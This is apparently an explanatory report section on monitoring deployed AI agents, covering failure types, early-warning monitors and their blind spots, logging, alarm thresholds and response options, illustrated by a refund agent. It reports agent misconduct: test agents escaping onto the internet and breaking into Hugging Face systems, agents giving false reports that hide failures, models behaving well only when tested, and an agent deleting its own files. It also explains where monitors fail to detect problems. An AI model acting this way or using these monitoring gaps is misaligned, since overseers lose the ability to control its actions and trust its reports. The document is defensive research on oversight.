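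Whether limited harm is acceptable depends on the use. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, believes such agents don't belong in safety-critical uses. OpenAI's figures don't really weaken this objection, because even a very low failure rate can be unacceptable when one failure could kill someone. David C says, less categorically, that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. By that standard, the shop can probably accept an agent that occasionally loses $50, but a hospital would need much stronger grounds to let an agent change a patient's medication without approval.

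David C also warns against waiting for a fix before taking these precautions. SQL injection had a known fix, yet attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after about a decade of break-ins. Companies are now adding language models to their products in a similar way, but no equivalent fix exists.

The table lists the repairs for each kind of failure. Changes to permissions and outside checks can limit the harm, but they don't remove the cause.

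| Failure | Model weights | Instructions, harness and tools | Permissions and outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text changes the goal | Retraining makes it rarer; no cure so far | A plan fixed in advance stops added steps | Spending caps and approval limit the loss |
| Planted memory | Retraining may make the agent less likely to store or follow it | Deleting the entry and everything derived from it repairs that case | Switching off long-term memory prevents a return in later runs |
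| Goal drift without an attacker | Newer models drift much less | Clearer goals and a fresh context often repair it | Approval catches some wrong actions |
| Action on something that does not exist | Retraining can help or make it worse | A check before the call can block it | A receiving service can reject the request |
| Valid action on the wrong target | Better models may make it rarer | Rules repair only the mix-ups they cover | A person can confirm costly actions |
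| False report after the harness drops a call | No change needed | Correcting the harness repairs it | Payment records expose it |
| False report that conceals a known failure | A full repair probably needs retraining | Clear errors and freedom to report failure make it rarer | Payment records expose it |
| Trust in an unsupported claim | Retraining can't restore a missing source | Source links and identity checks can repair it if every component supports them | Narrow permissions limit the loss |

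## Warning before a run fails

Operators who cannot remove the cause of a failure may still be able to interrupt a run before it does damage. An early-warning monitor estimates after every step whether the run is heading for any kind of failure, whereas a goal-manipulation detector covers only one kind. Predicting the outcome midway is difficult because a run may recover after looking bad, or look fine when it can no longer succeed.

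### Between onset and harm

A useful alarm comes between onset, the step where the run first goes wrong, and the harm. In the run where a delivery note led the refund agent to pay out on twelve extra orders, onset was the step where the agent planned those refunds. It paid the first $38 two steps later. An alarm between those two steps would have saved all $456, one after the fourth wrong refund would have saved $304, and one just before the final reply would have saved nothing.

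Researchers usually measure lead time to the end of the run, because a recorded run has a clear end but the moment of harm is seldom marked. The harm happens before the run ends, so a shop would get less warning in practice than the measured lead time.

A monitor must also keep false alarms to a rate staff can handle, using only what is in the record so far. *Dream2Discern* (2026), which predicts failures in multi-agent systems, excludes later messages, the run's final length and its outcome as inputs.

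Evaluations can accidentally give a monitor information about a run's final length. Some test the monitor a quarter of the way through each run, a point nobody can identify while the run is still going. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, rebuilt one published predictor and found an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark (0.5 is no better than guessing). When tested at a fixed turn, after seeing about the same number of turns, it scored 0.566. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614, so much of the difference between the predictor's two scores came from information that a live monitor would not have.

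### Why early alarms miss more failures

Most steps of a failed run look ordinary. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges rate every turn of failed runs from five datasets, including customer support and tool use. The judges rated only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns as highly relevant to the failure, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run. The judges knew how each run had ended, so the same turns might be less informative to a live monitor.

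Suppose the shop accepts false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. Early on, failing and healthy runs look much alike, so a threshold high enough to stay within that limit also misses most failing runs. Waiting makes the two easier to tell apart and raises recall, but it leaves less time to act before the run fails. Lowering the threshold gives earlier alarms but also more false ones.

Agents also change course during a run. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open-weight models to state their confidence after every step of long research tasks. Confidence at the last step predicted failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither confidence nor any other uncertainty measure exceeded 0.60, and even at 90% of the run all were below 0.70. Because these points are percentages of the finished run, the scores would, if anything, overstate how well the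 early signals work.

The researchers attribute much of this to agents switching from one line of search to another. In one of the three benchmarks, 87% of runs contained an explicit change of direction, with 8.5 changes per run on average. An agent may have low confidence at step four in a search that it drops at step five. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence is low. This suits a research agent, whose answer does no harm until somebody uses it, but a refund agent may have paid the refund before it finishes.

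A monitor can also wait until it has enough evidence to make a prediction. The monitor in *Divergent Paths* (2026) ends a run early only if it estimates the chance of success to be above 90% or below 10%. It stopped 45% of runs on one tool-use benchmark and 37% on another, and its predictions for those runs were right 84% and 90% of the time, respectively. The other runs continued to the end without a warning.

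### Adding up small surprises

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that works in five steps and learns only from healthy runs, so it needs no examples of failure.

1. Software turns each step of the run into 43 numbers. They describe the text (including tool results), the model's uncertainty about its own words, and the action, including how long it took and whether it caused an error.
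2. A small network predicts the next step's numbers. Most of its connections are random and never change. Only the last layer learns, which takes 1.7 seconds.
3. The monitor compares the prediction with what happened and scales the error by what is normal in healthy runs. The result, z, is the surprise at that step.
4. It adds the surprises up over time, separately for text, uncertainty and actions.
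5. It raises an alarm when the largest of the three totals passes a threshold. Dubey sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5%, ever exceed it.

The fourth step uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

S_t is the total after step t, and k is an allowance the monitor subtracts at every step so that normal variation does not build up. The total can't fall below zero, so a long stretch of normal steps doesn't offset later trouble.

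If every step is slightly unusual (z = 1) and the allowance is k = 0.5, the total grows by 0.5 per step, and the alarm sounds once it exceeds 3.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total S | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The alarm comes at step seven because the total at step six only equals the threshold. A rule that flagged single steps with a surprise above 3 would never have raised an alarm.

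The allowance delays the alarm. Lowering it to 0.25 would bring the alarm forward to step five, but ordinary variation in healthy runs would also accumulate faster, so the threshold would have to rise. If the surprise stayed at 0.4, below the original allowance, the total would remain at zero however long the run lasted.

Dubey tested how much accumulating evidence across steps improves detection by comparing the monitor with a simpler detector that scores each step separately, using 1,002 runs with injected failures. The monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the run ended within three steps of the failure's onset, 14 points higher when it ended four to eight steps after onset, and 40 points higher when it ended nine or more steps after. Accumulating evidence would therefore help little in a short refund run.

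### What the monitor detects

Dubey's collection has 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, made with three small open-weight models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of runs with real tools is 770 in the introduction, but a later section describes all the runs as using real tools. Most of the tests inject a known fault into a run and check whether the monitor detects it. Detection in nine datasets from real agents depended heavily on the type of fault.

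| Injected failure | Share detected, by dataset |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to more | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine |
| The goal changes abruptly | 66–86% in four of five |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor is much better at detecting odd behaviour than bad data. Adding nine measurements, such as whether a result resembles the query, raised its detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%. On one dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an LLM judge, caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of runs with corrupted context, while the monitor caught every run with corrupted context. Overall, the judge detected 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy runs.

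The monitor has to be refitted when the agent's model changes. After learning from healthy runs by Qwen2.5 7B, it scored an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than chance, on runs by Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools, and it raised an alarm on 75% of the healthy ones. When Dubey refitted it on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. Refitting is quick but requires healthy runs collected under the new conditions, and Dubey warns that the temperature setting (how random the model's output is) and the set of tools have to match too. If a provider updated a hosted model, the monitor could start flagging most of the shop's healthy runs.

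The monitors did poorly on naturally occurring failures. Dubey ran an agent 30 times at a high temperature without injecting anything, and 11 runs failed. Seven stopped without an answer, three contained made-up counts, and one mixed in unsupported material. With their existing calibration, the monitors caught one of the three made-up counts and tended to give failed runs lower suspicion scores than healthy ones (AUROC 0.31–0.42). Even a version fitted to healthy runs at the same temperature raised false alarms on 36% of those healthy runs.

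Eleven failures are too few to estimate any rate precisely. Dubey planned a larger test of made-up results that required at least ten cases, but 55 runs produced only two, so Dubey makes no claim about detection from that study. Almost all the evidence that the monitor works therefore comes from injected faults.

### Recomputing the total, and trying again

For tasks whose answer is a total, Dubey also wrote a deterministic check that recomputes the total from the tool results the agent received and compares it with the agent's answer. On the same runs, the check did better than the monitor on both counts.

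| | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

A second check, that the agent had made every call the task required, raised the share of failures caught to 96%. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the fairer figures come from 120 later runs with the checks unchanged. In those runs, the first check caught 54% of failures, and adding the second raised this to 93%. The checks raised no false alarms on the 64 healthy runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%.

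These checks need no refitting when the model changes. On Llama 3.1 8B, they caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms, though only ten runs were healthy. They work only where code can recompute the answer and someone can list the required calls, as with a refund that should match the price of the order.

The total can be checked only after the agent drafts its answer, but still before the customer receives it. A third check works earlier in the run by testing whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of runs with corrupted context, nearly always within one step of the corruption starting.

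Dubey then tested whether an alarm could lead to a repair. Software rolled each of 55 wrong runs back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there. Because a second attempt can succeed by luck, one version added nothing to the prompt.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Wrong runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
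| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The finding, including the values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

After correcting for the number of comparisons, only the 45% result is clearly better than retrying with no new information. The agent did no better when it received the values, even though 26 of those 55 hints contained the correct total. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%, used about one extra model call per run, and did not make any correct run wrong.

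A retry can't help when the tool itself is broken. In a small live test with five runs for each of five kinds of injected fault, retrying worked only when the fault was a changed goal, and then in four of five runs. Runs stuck in a loop were not repaired, but they ended after 10 steps instead of 30.

The rollback also restores only the conversation. If the refund agent has already paid the wrong customer, going back three steps in the transcript will not return the money. The shop would have to place both its checks and its rollback point before the payment.

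### Learning from how runs ended

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from records of successful and failed runs. The only label is each run's final outcome, so nobody has to mark where a run went wrong.

The monitor receives seven fields for each step: metadata, what the agent observed, its action, the tool, the arguments, the result and the status. Once per benchmark, a language model proposes how to extract these fields from the logs, and no language model runs after that. The monitor converts the text to weighted word counts and sorts each step into one of 16 or 32 event types that it learned by itself.

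A recurrent network with a compact memory of the run then updates a risk score, an estimate of the probability that the run will end in failure within H more steps. For training, a step is labeled risky if the run failed and no more than H steps remained. With H = 3, the last four steps of a failed 20-step run are labeled risky. With no limit on H, all 20 are, including those before anything had gone wrong.

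To set the alarm threshold, Huang and colleagues record the highest risk score in each successful run that the network has not trained on. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, they place the threshold just above the value that roughly 90% of these scores do not exceed. With 718 such runs from the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, the threshold is just above the 648th-lowest of these scores, so at most 70 runs would have raised an alarm.

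The share of failed runs that the monitor caught, averaged over the values of H, ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. The table compares the shortest horizon with an unlimited one. Lead time is the share of the run remaining when the monitor raises an alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Recall, H = 3 | Lead time, H = 3 | Recall, no limit | Lead time, no limit |
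|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

The much longer warning lowered recall somewhat on three of the four benchmarks, but on WebArena both warning time and recall rose. At H = 3, the customer-service monitor caught almost every failure, but it typically gave only two or three steps of warning in runs that average 15.5 steps.

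An alarm with high recall can also come too late to be useful. One of the older methods in the comparison caught every failed run on three benchmarks, but its average lead time was only 4% to 8% of the run's length.

The 10% false-alarm rate is a target. On τ²-Bench, the actual rate averaged between 10.8% and 13.1%, depending on H. As with hijack detectors, precision would be much lower in a shop where few runs fail.

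### Runs that broke the rules and still passed

Staff can't see from a risk score what to look at, so PrefixGuard also builds a state model, a small diagram in which each event moves the run from one state to another. The software starts with a tree of all event sequences in the training data and merges branches that have similar risks and continuations. The resulting models averaged 5 to 32 states, depending on the setting, and kept about 91% of the network's performance at ranking risky steps.

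In one phone-support task, two agents began the same way while trying to restore picture messaging. One checked the network mode, switched it to 4G/5G and succeeded. The other called a tool it did not have, repeated earlier repairs and left the phone on 2G. The state model shows where the two runs diverged, and the failed run entered an alarm state at step 13 of 20.

Huang and colleagues also combined the state model with five written rules for a retail agent, such as requiring refunds to go to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. They confirmed every suspected violation in the original record. Of 265 runs the benchmark scored as successes, 21 (7.9%) broke at least one rule, compared with 19 of 94 failed runs. The most common violation was an operation that the order's status did not allow. In five of those 21 successful runs, the tools never rejected the forbidden action.

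A monitor that learns from final outcomes treats those 21 runs as examples of healthy behaviour. If the benchmark scored a run as a success despite a refund to the wrong card, the monitor's training gives it no basis for warning about the refund, and a correct warning would count as a false alarm. The shop would also need the written rules.

### A failing run or just a hard task?

A monitor can appear to predict failures well when it only recognises difficult tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt the failure rate of its task has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Among attempts at the same task it is no better than guessing, because they all get the same score. It could help a company choose which tasks to give an agent, but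 it can't identify which attempts at a task to interrupt.

The researchers therefore compared failed and successful attempts at the same task by the same model. Within the first few steps, the monitors they tested scored about 0.50 to 0.55. Scores rose later in some datasets, reaching 0.65 after 20 turns in one, but stayed at chance in another that used a stronger model. Across 17 models, failures by more capable models tended to be harder to predict. Dubey's monitor, one of those tested, scored only 0.44 to 0.55 through the first 30 steps of coding runs, even with different tasks mixed together.

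They did not test PrefixGuard, but the same doubt applies to it. Every task in its test data also appears in its training data, and its inputs include text that could identify the task. It may therefore give some early warnings only because agents often fail at that kind of task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured its performance on new tasks or agents.

In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only when a monitor's within-task score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The shop could probably accept a weaker monitor if an alarm only prompted an employee to check a refund before it went out, since a false alarm would then waste a minute rather than the whole run.

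### Monitors that look for the first mistake

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to monitor a multi-agent run as it unfolds. After each step, the model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and identifies the mistaken step and the responsible agent. It is meant to find the earliest step whose correction would have allowed the run to succeed. The model identified the right step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 2.4% of healthy ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, identified the right step in 54.0% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 43.2% of healthy ones.

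In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on more than 60,000 runs, half of them with an inserted error. It reached an F1 score of 82% for detecting faulty runs and located the error in 54% of cases, up from 6% before training. On a type of task left out of training, it detected faulty runs almost as well as when trained on that type, but it located only 38% of errors. This lower figure matters because errors are located so that a run can be rolled back to just before them, though the experiments did not try this.

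Like PrefixGuard, Baidya and colleagues' method learns from the final outcomes of runs, so nobody has to mark the mistakes in them. One model identifies the turns in complete runs that best explain the outcome, and a second learns to recognise such turns as they happen. Operators can choose between earlier and more accurate alarms by changing one setting, without retraining. On customer-support conversations, the method's best accuracy was 87.4%, about the same as an LLM judge's 87.2%. It cost between 1,100 and 3,700 times less per decision than calling GPT-5.2 after every turn.

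A model that reads every step in full may catch information that Dubey's 43 numbers leave out. But the labels for first mistakes are doubtful. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs and measured how often it still succeeded. The success rate should drop at a step that caused the failure. Four LLM judges marked the first mistake in each run. The success rate did not drop at 66% of the marked steps, and only 7 of the 162 marks were on the decisive step. Two of the judges also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

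The labels were also a poor guide to where to restart a run. In a calculation from the recorded results, restarting runs from the point where the success rate had collapsed raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting from the point a judge had marked slightly lowered it.

### Injected and natural failures

Injecting a fault avoids this labelling problem, because the researcher knows exactly where the fault is. It also makes the test easier, because an injected fault usually has one cause and a sudden start. Zhang and colleagues discard any injected run in which the agents recovered, so every remaining fault is fatal. A natural failure may build up over several steps, and the agent may still have a fair chance of recovering after its first mistake.

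Injected faults can also differ in kind from natural ones. Dubey's main tests used loops, tool errors, changes of goal and corrupted data, but most of the 11 natural failures were runs that just stopped. Success at detecting loops would not have predicted how the monitor handled runs that stopped.

Natural failures may leave little time as well. Dubey tested the monitor on AgentForesight's dataset, which mixes injected and natural failures. It ranked runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at a false-alarm target of 5% it detected only 4.8% of the failures. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of onset, before the total could build up.

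### Failures that give no early warning

A run that stops halfway may contain only normal steps, so its record may show nothing unusual until it has failed. Dubey caught all seven such runs with a five-line check for an empty last step or an unanswered tool call, but the check works only after the run has stopped.

An agent can make up a figure without changing its behaviour. In one of Dubey's natural cases, the running total stayed flat, but a check that traced each amount to a tool result caught the fabrication. That check still passes if the tool returns a wrong but believable price.

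Slow goal drift is hard to detect because each step is close to the one before. Dubey found that every monitor based on surprise missed it, and that comparing the agent's output across the whole run gave only a weak signal.

Many refund errors happen in a single step, such as refunding the wrong one of a customer's two orders. The first mistake is then also the harmful action, so a monitor that waits for a step to finish cannot warn in time. Only a check before execution could stop the payment, and that check can miss an otherwise valid refund on the wrong order.

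## What monitoring a released agent requires

To monitor a released agent, an operator needs a good detector and access to a record of what the agent read and did. The detector can recognise a failing run only if it receives that record. The operator also needs a baseline of healthy runs from the same deployment, an alarm threshold suited to the consequences of false alarms, and a person or program that can stop the agent in time.

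Practitioners report trouble with all of these. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), divides monitoring into six categories. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies.

| Category | Question | Example of a problem in the shop |
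|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The agent requests refunds on orders that do not exist |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | The harness drops some calls to the payment tool |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Customers read about refunds that never happened |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | A delivery note changes the agent's goal |
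| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | The agent keeps customers' addresses for too long |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Agents in many shops turn down the same group of customers |

The workshop participants discussed human factors more, and security less, than the papers did. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and excerpts but measured nothing themselves, so their report is good evidence of what practitioners find hard but not of how often monitoring fails.

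### A record of inputs, tool calls and results

David C advises companies to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its API calls (requests to other software). For the shop, that means the prompt as the model received it, the model's raw output, and every tool call with its arguments and result. A log of only emails and replies would be much smaller, but it would leave out the planted delivery note, which reached the agent in a tool result, and a refund request that the harness discarded.

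The log should also include failed tool calls. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an attack before it works, so failed calls may reveal it early. Suppose an email gets the shop's agent to request a $500 refund, and the harness refuses because of the $50 cap. The shop loses no money, but the attacker learns that the agent follows instructions in emails. If the shop logs only completed refunds, it won't find out about the attack until a later attempt stays below the cap.

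This advice comes from experience, and David C gives no figures for how well it works. Agents also make failed calls without any attacker, as they did when they looked for missing files in the coding runs, and no call failed in the run with the twelve extra refunds. A cluster of failures from one sender is worth investigating, but the absence of failures is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

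Workshop participants said logging is difficult when a system's components run in different places. For groups of agents, Rao and colleagues also cite communication delays that make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. As a result, a payment could appear in the shop's logs before the summary that caused it.

The agent must not be able to edit the log used to monitor it. Ash, the live agent that deleted its own memory and configuration files for an impostor, could presumably have deleted a log stored beside them.

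### Access to the record

A complete record is little help to a shop that can't read it. Who can read it depends on how the agent is deployed.

| | Developer hosts the agent | Customer runs the agent, model stays hosted | Customer runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the logs | The developer sees the whole run; the shop sees what the developer shows it, plus its own payment records | The shop sees the tool calls and results; the model provider sees the prompts and outputs that pass through its servers | The shop sees everything, including the model's activations; the original developer sees nothing |
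| Who can switch the monitor off | The developer | The shop can switch off its own; the provider controls any monitor on its servers | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can respond | The developer can stop the agent for all customers; the shop can disconnect it from its systems | The shop can stop the agent or change its permissions; the provider can block the account | Whoever runs the copy; outsiders can only refuse its requests |

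When the developer hosts the agent, the developer and the shop may each hold only half of the evidence. The developer has the trajectory but can't tell whether the shop really recalled a batch of kettles. The shop knows about its recalls and can see the payments, but it may not see the tool result that led to those payments. Workshop participants called this "information asymmetry in monitoring".

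Access to training data can determine whether anyone finds a manipulated goal. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Few customers of a hosted model will see its training data.

A careful operator can monitor its own agent best when it runs downloaded weights, but someone who runs a copy for fraud is very unlikely to install a monitor. One participant described open-weight models in general as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

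Privacy is a serious objection to collecting all this. A full log of the refund agent would contain names, addresses, complaints and perhaps an illness that a customer gave as the reason for a return. Rao and colleagues note that the law may forbid a company to share such logs without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Removing names isn't always enough, because timestamps and an agent's activity may still identify the user.

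Some monitoring tools report only summaries of many conversations. These could tell a shop that refund complaints are rising, but staff couldn't use them to trace one payment to one email. Deleting logs quickly also makes payments harder to trace. If a false memory saved in March causes a payment in June, the shop needs three months of records to find the source.

The shop can reduce the exposure without giving up the record. Checking that a refund matches an order takes only an order number and an amount, so the check can leave out the customer's story. Where a language model has to read the full text, the shop can run one on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, came to do this while investigating an intrusion. It first sent its logs to commercial models, but their safety filters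 blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack material. It then used an open-weight model on its own servers, which also kept the logs and the credentials in them inside the company. A small shop may not have the hardware and staff to do this.

### A baseline of healthy runs

A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour needs a baseline of how the agent usually behaves with its particular tools and customers. Workshop participants asked whether operators had set such baselines, and wanted agreed limits on how far an agent may depart from one before somebody reviews it.

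The shop would need many runs to establish a baseline, because an agent given the same task twice may do it in two different ways. Somebody would also have to confirm that those runs were healthy. Rao and colleagues found that reliable labels of this kind are often late, expensive or unavailable. With a refund, for example, the shop might learn that something went wrong only when a customer complains weeks later.

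The baseline also goes out of date. Rao and colleagues use "drift" for changes in the data a system receives or in how well it performs, which is broader than an agent's gradual departure from its goal. If the shop starts selling furniture, its customers' emails will change even though the agent is the same. The agent itself may change if the provider updates the model, and Dubey's monitor had to be refitted when that happened. Participants named vendors' rapid releases as an obstacle to monitoring. A customer who can't keep the model version fixed may not know when to collect a new baseline.

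Acting on alarms makes drift harder to measure. Once staff stop suspicious refunds, the shop no longer learns how those runs would have ended, so it can't easily tell whether the agent has improved or the staff are catching its mistakes. A participant raised this tight loop between monitoring and intervention as a problem, but the workshops produced no answer.

Deceptive behaviour can also make a baseline taken from a test misleading, because a model that recognises the test may behave well during it and differently afterwards. The shop can take its baseline from ordinary work instead, but that won't help if the model can tell which actions the monitor covers. Deceptive behaviour is the only barrier that Rao and colleagues list specifically for security monitoring, and NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, classes methods for detecting deception as underexplored.

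### A threshold that fits the cost of false alarms

When manipulated runs are rare, most alarms are false even with a good monitor. Whether that matters depends on how much work or disruption each alarm causes and what harm it can prevent.

Suppose an employee needs three minutes to check an alarm, at a cost of $1.50. With the monitor that produced about 12 alarms for each manipulated run, the shop would pay roughly $18 to find one such run, which is worthwhile if it prevents a $38 refund. At the same attack rate, AlignmentCheck with Llama as judge would produce about 193 alarms for each manipulated run, so the shop would pay about $290 to prevent the same refund. A hospital might gladly pay $290 to stop one dangerous change to a prescription. Whether a monitor is worth its cost depends on the deployment, which is a good reason not to accept a vendor's default threshold.

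The calculation leaves out two effects of false alarms. A false alarm that holds up a refund annoys an honest customer, and staff who see eleven false alarms for every real one may stop reading carefully. The calculation also assumes the alarm comes before the payment. If it comes later, the $18 pays only for finding out that something went wrong.

Cost, like privacy, is a real objection to monitoring. Workshop participants mentioned the expense of comprehensive monitoring, especially for long agent tasks and wherever a person has to be involved, and some companies may decide against it. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", using a slightly weaker model or running it in a more expensive way, to keep agents easy to monitor. A competitor that avoids this tax can offer a cheaper product.

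Skilled staff are scarce too. One participant warned that an organisation with too few AI experts could end up with blind spots and too much confidence in its monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Two Sandbox Escapes, One Coalition, and 622 Patches* (2026) summarises a panel where security specialists thought that an AI model's operator, rather than its developer, bears most of the cost of fixing vulnerabilities. The panel gave no figures, but this view fits the shop's position, since the shop would pay to check alarms about a model it can't repair.

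Simple checks in ordinary code avoid much of this expense, but participants worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data is easy to get. For example, a shop could check order numbers thoroughly but never check whether customers got the right refund.

### Somebody able to act in time

One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" An article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, argues that a company needs more than an organisational chart to answer this. The company should be able to name the reviewer and state what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and where the case goes next.

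In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally illustrated the difficulty when they got onto the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff trace it to a test but decide not to stop the run. |
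| 5 July | After an internal service fails, another alert leads staff to discover that agents have compromised it. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it detected an intrusion earlier in the week. It does not yet know whose agents were responsible. |
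| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |

Fortune (2026), citing a later report by Hugging Face, dates the start of the attack to 9 July. According to OpenAI's dates, 12 days passed from when the agents first accessed the internet to when the company realised they were probably behind the intrusion. By then the intrusion had been over for a week.

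Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its software used a language model to sort through security logs, and several signals together revealed the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The two companies made the connection three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and they compared their findings.

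These agents were not a released product, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the tests, so the incident is weak evidence about how long failures in released agents go unnoticed. But OpenAI controlled the model, the harness and the permissions, and it received an alert two weeks before the intrusion. The alert didn't prevent the intrusion because nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood it. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

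OpenAI also states that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made this assessment after learning what to look for. The more important change may be a new rule for handling alerts. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Now, if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

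Thirty minutes would be too slow for the refund agent, which could pay all thirteen customers before an employee opened the alert. The harness would have to hold the payment automatically until an employee decided whether to allow it. Slower failures still require someone on duty. The intruding agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

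Outsiders also need a way to report problems, because a customer or payment company may notice one before the operator does. The NIST workshops found that these reporting channels are poorly developed. Participants didn't know where to report problems with a model's behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws. Existing incident databases use different criteria, and companies have little incentive to publish their own failures. If Hugging Face had kept its intrusion private, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

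### What an alarm can trigger without a patch

Even when nobody can repair the agent, an alarm can lead to five kinds of response.

| Response | What it can prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | Any further action in that run | Payments already made, and the same fault in the next run |
| Require human approval | Costly actions that a person recognises as wrong | Mistakes that look reasonable on the approval screen |
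| Withdraw credentials | Use of a particular service, such as payments | Access through other accounts or routes |
| Narrow the permissions | A whole type of action, such as refunds without a complaint | Wrong actions within the remaining permissions |
| Retire the agent | All further failures by that agent | The work it did, and any copies elsewhere |

A pause is the easiest response to reverse, so the shop can use it on weak evidence. The shop should decide in advance what happens to a half-finished case, or a customer may get the money without an explanation. Human approval suits actions that are rare and expensive, since people stop reading requests that come too often.

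Credentials are useful because the company that issued them can withdraw them without controlling the agent. Hugging Face replaced the ones the intruders had taken before it knew whose agents they were. For a downloaded model that nobody can recall, withdrawing credentials may be the only response open to outsiders. The payment company can refuse the copy's requests even though it can't stop the copy from running. But withdrawal has to cover every route. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, and three days later agents found another way onto the internet.

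Narrower permissions last longer than a pause and are more disruptive, because they also stop legitimate work. The shop could limit the agent to one refund per email. This would have prevented the twelve extra payments, but it would also inconvenience a customer who returns two kettles.

Retirement is appropriate when the failures keep coming back and the agent's remaining permissions are still dangerous. A host can retire an agent for everyone, but a shop can retire only its own. Finding every copy takes time even inside one company. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the family of models involved. It then found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. If the shop replaces its agent, it should check the old agent's memory before passing that memory to the new one, which may otherwise inherit a planted preference.

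### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of this monitoring compulsory, mainly for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing whether a person is creditworthy, and systems that are part of certain regulated products. An agent that handles refunds for kettles would probably not be high-risk. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work.

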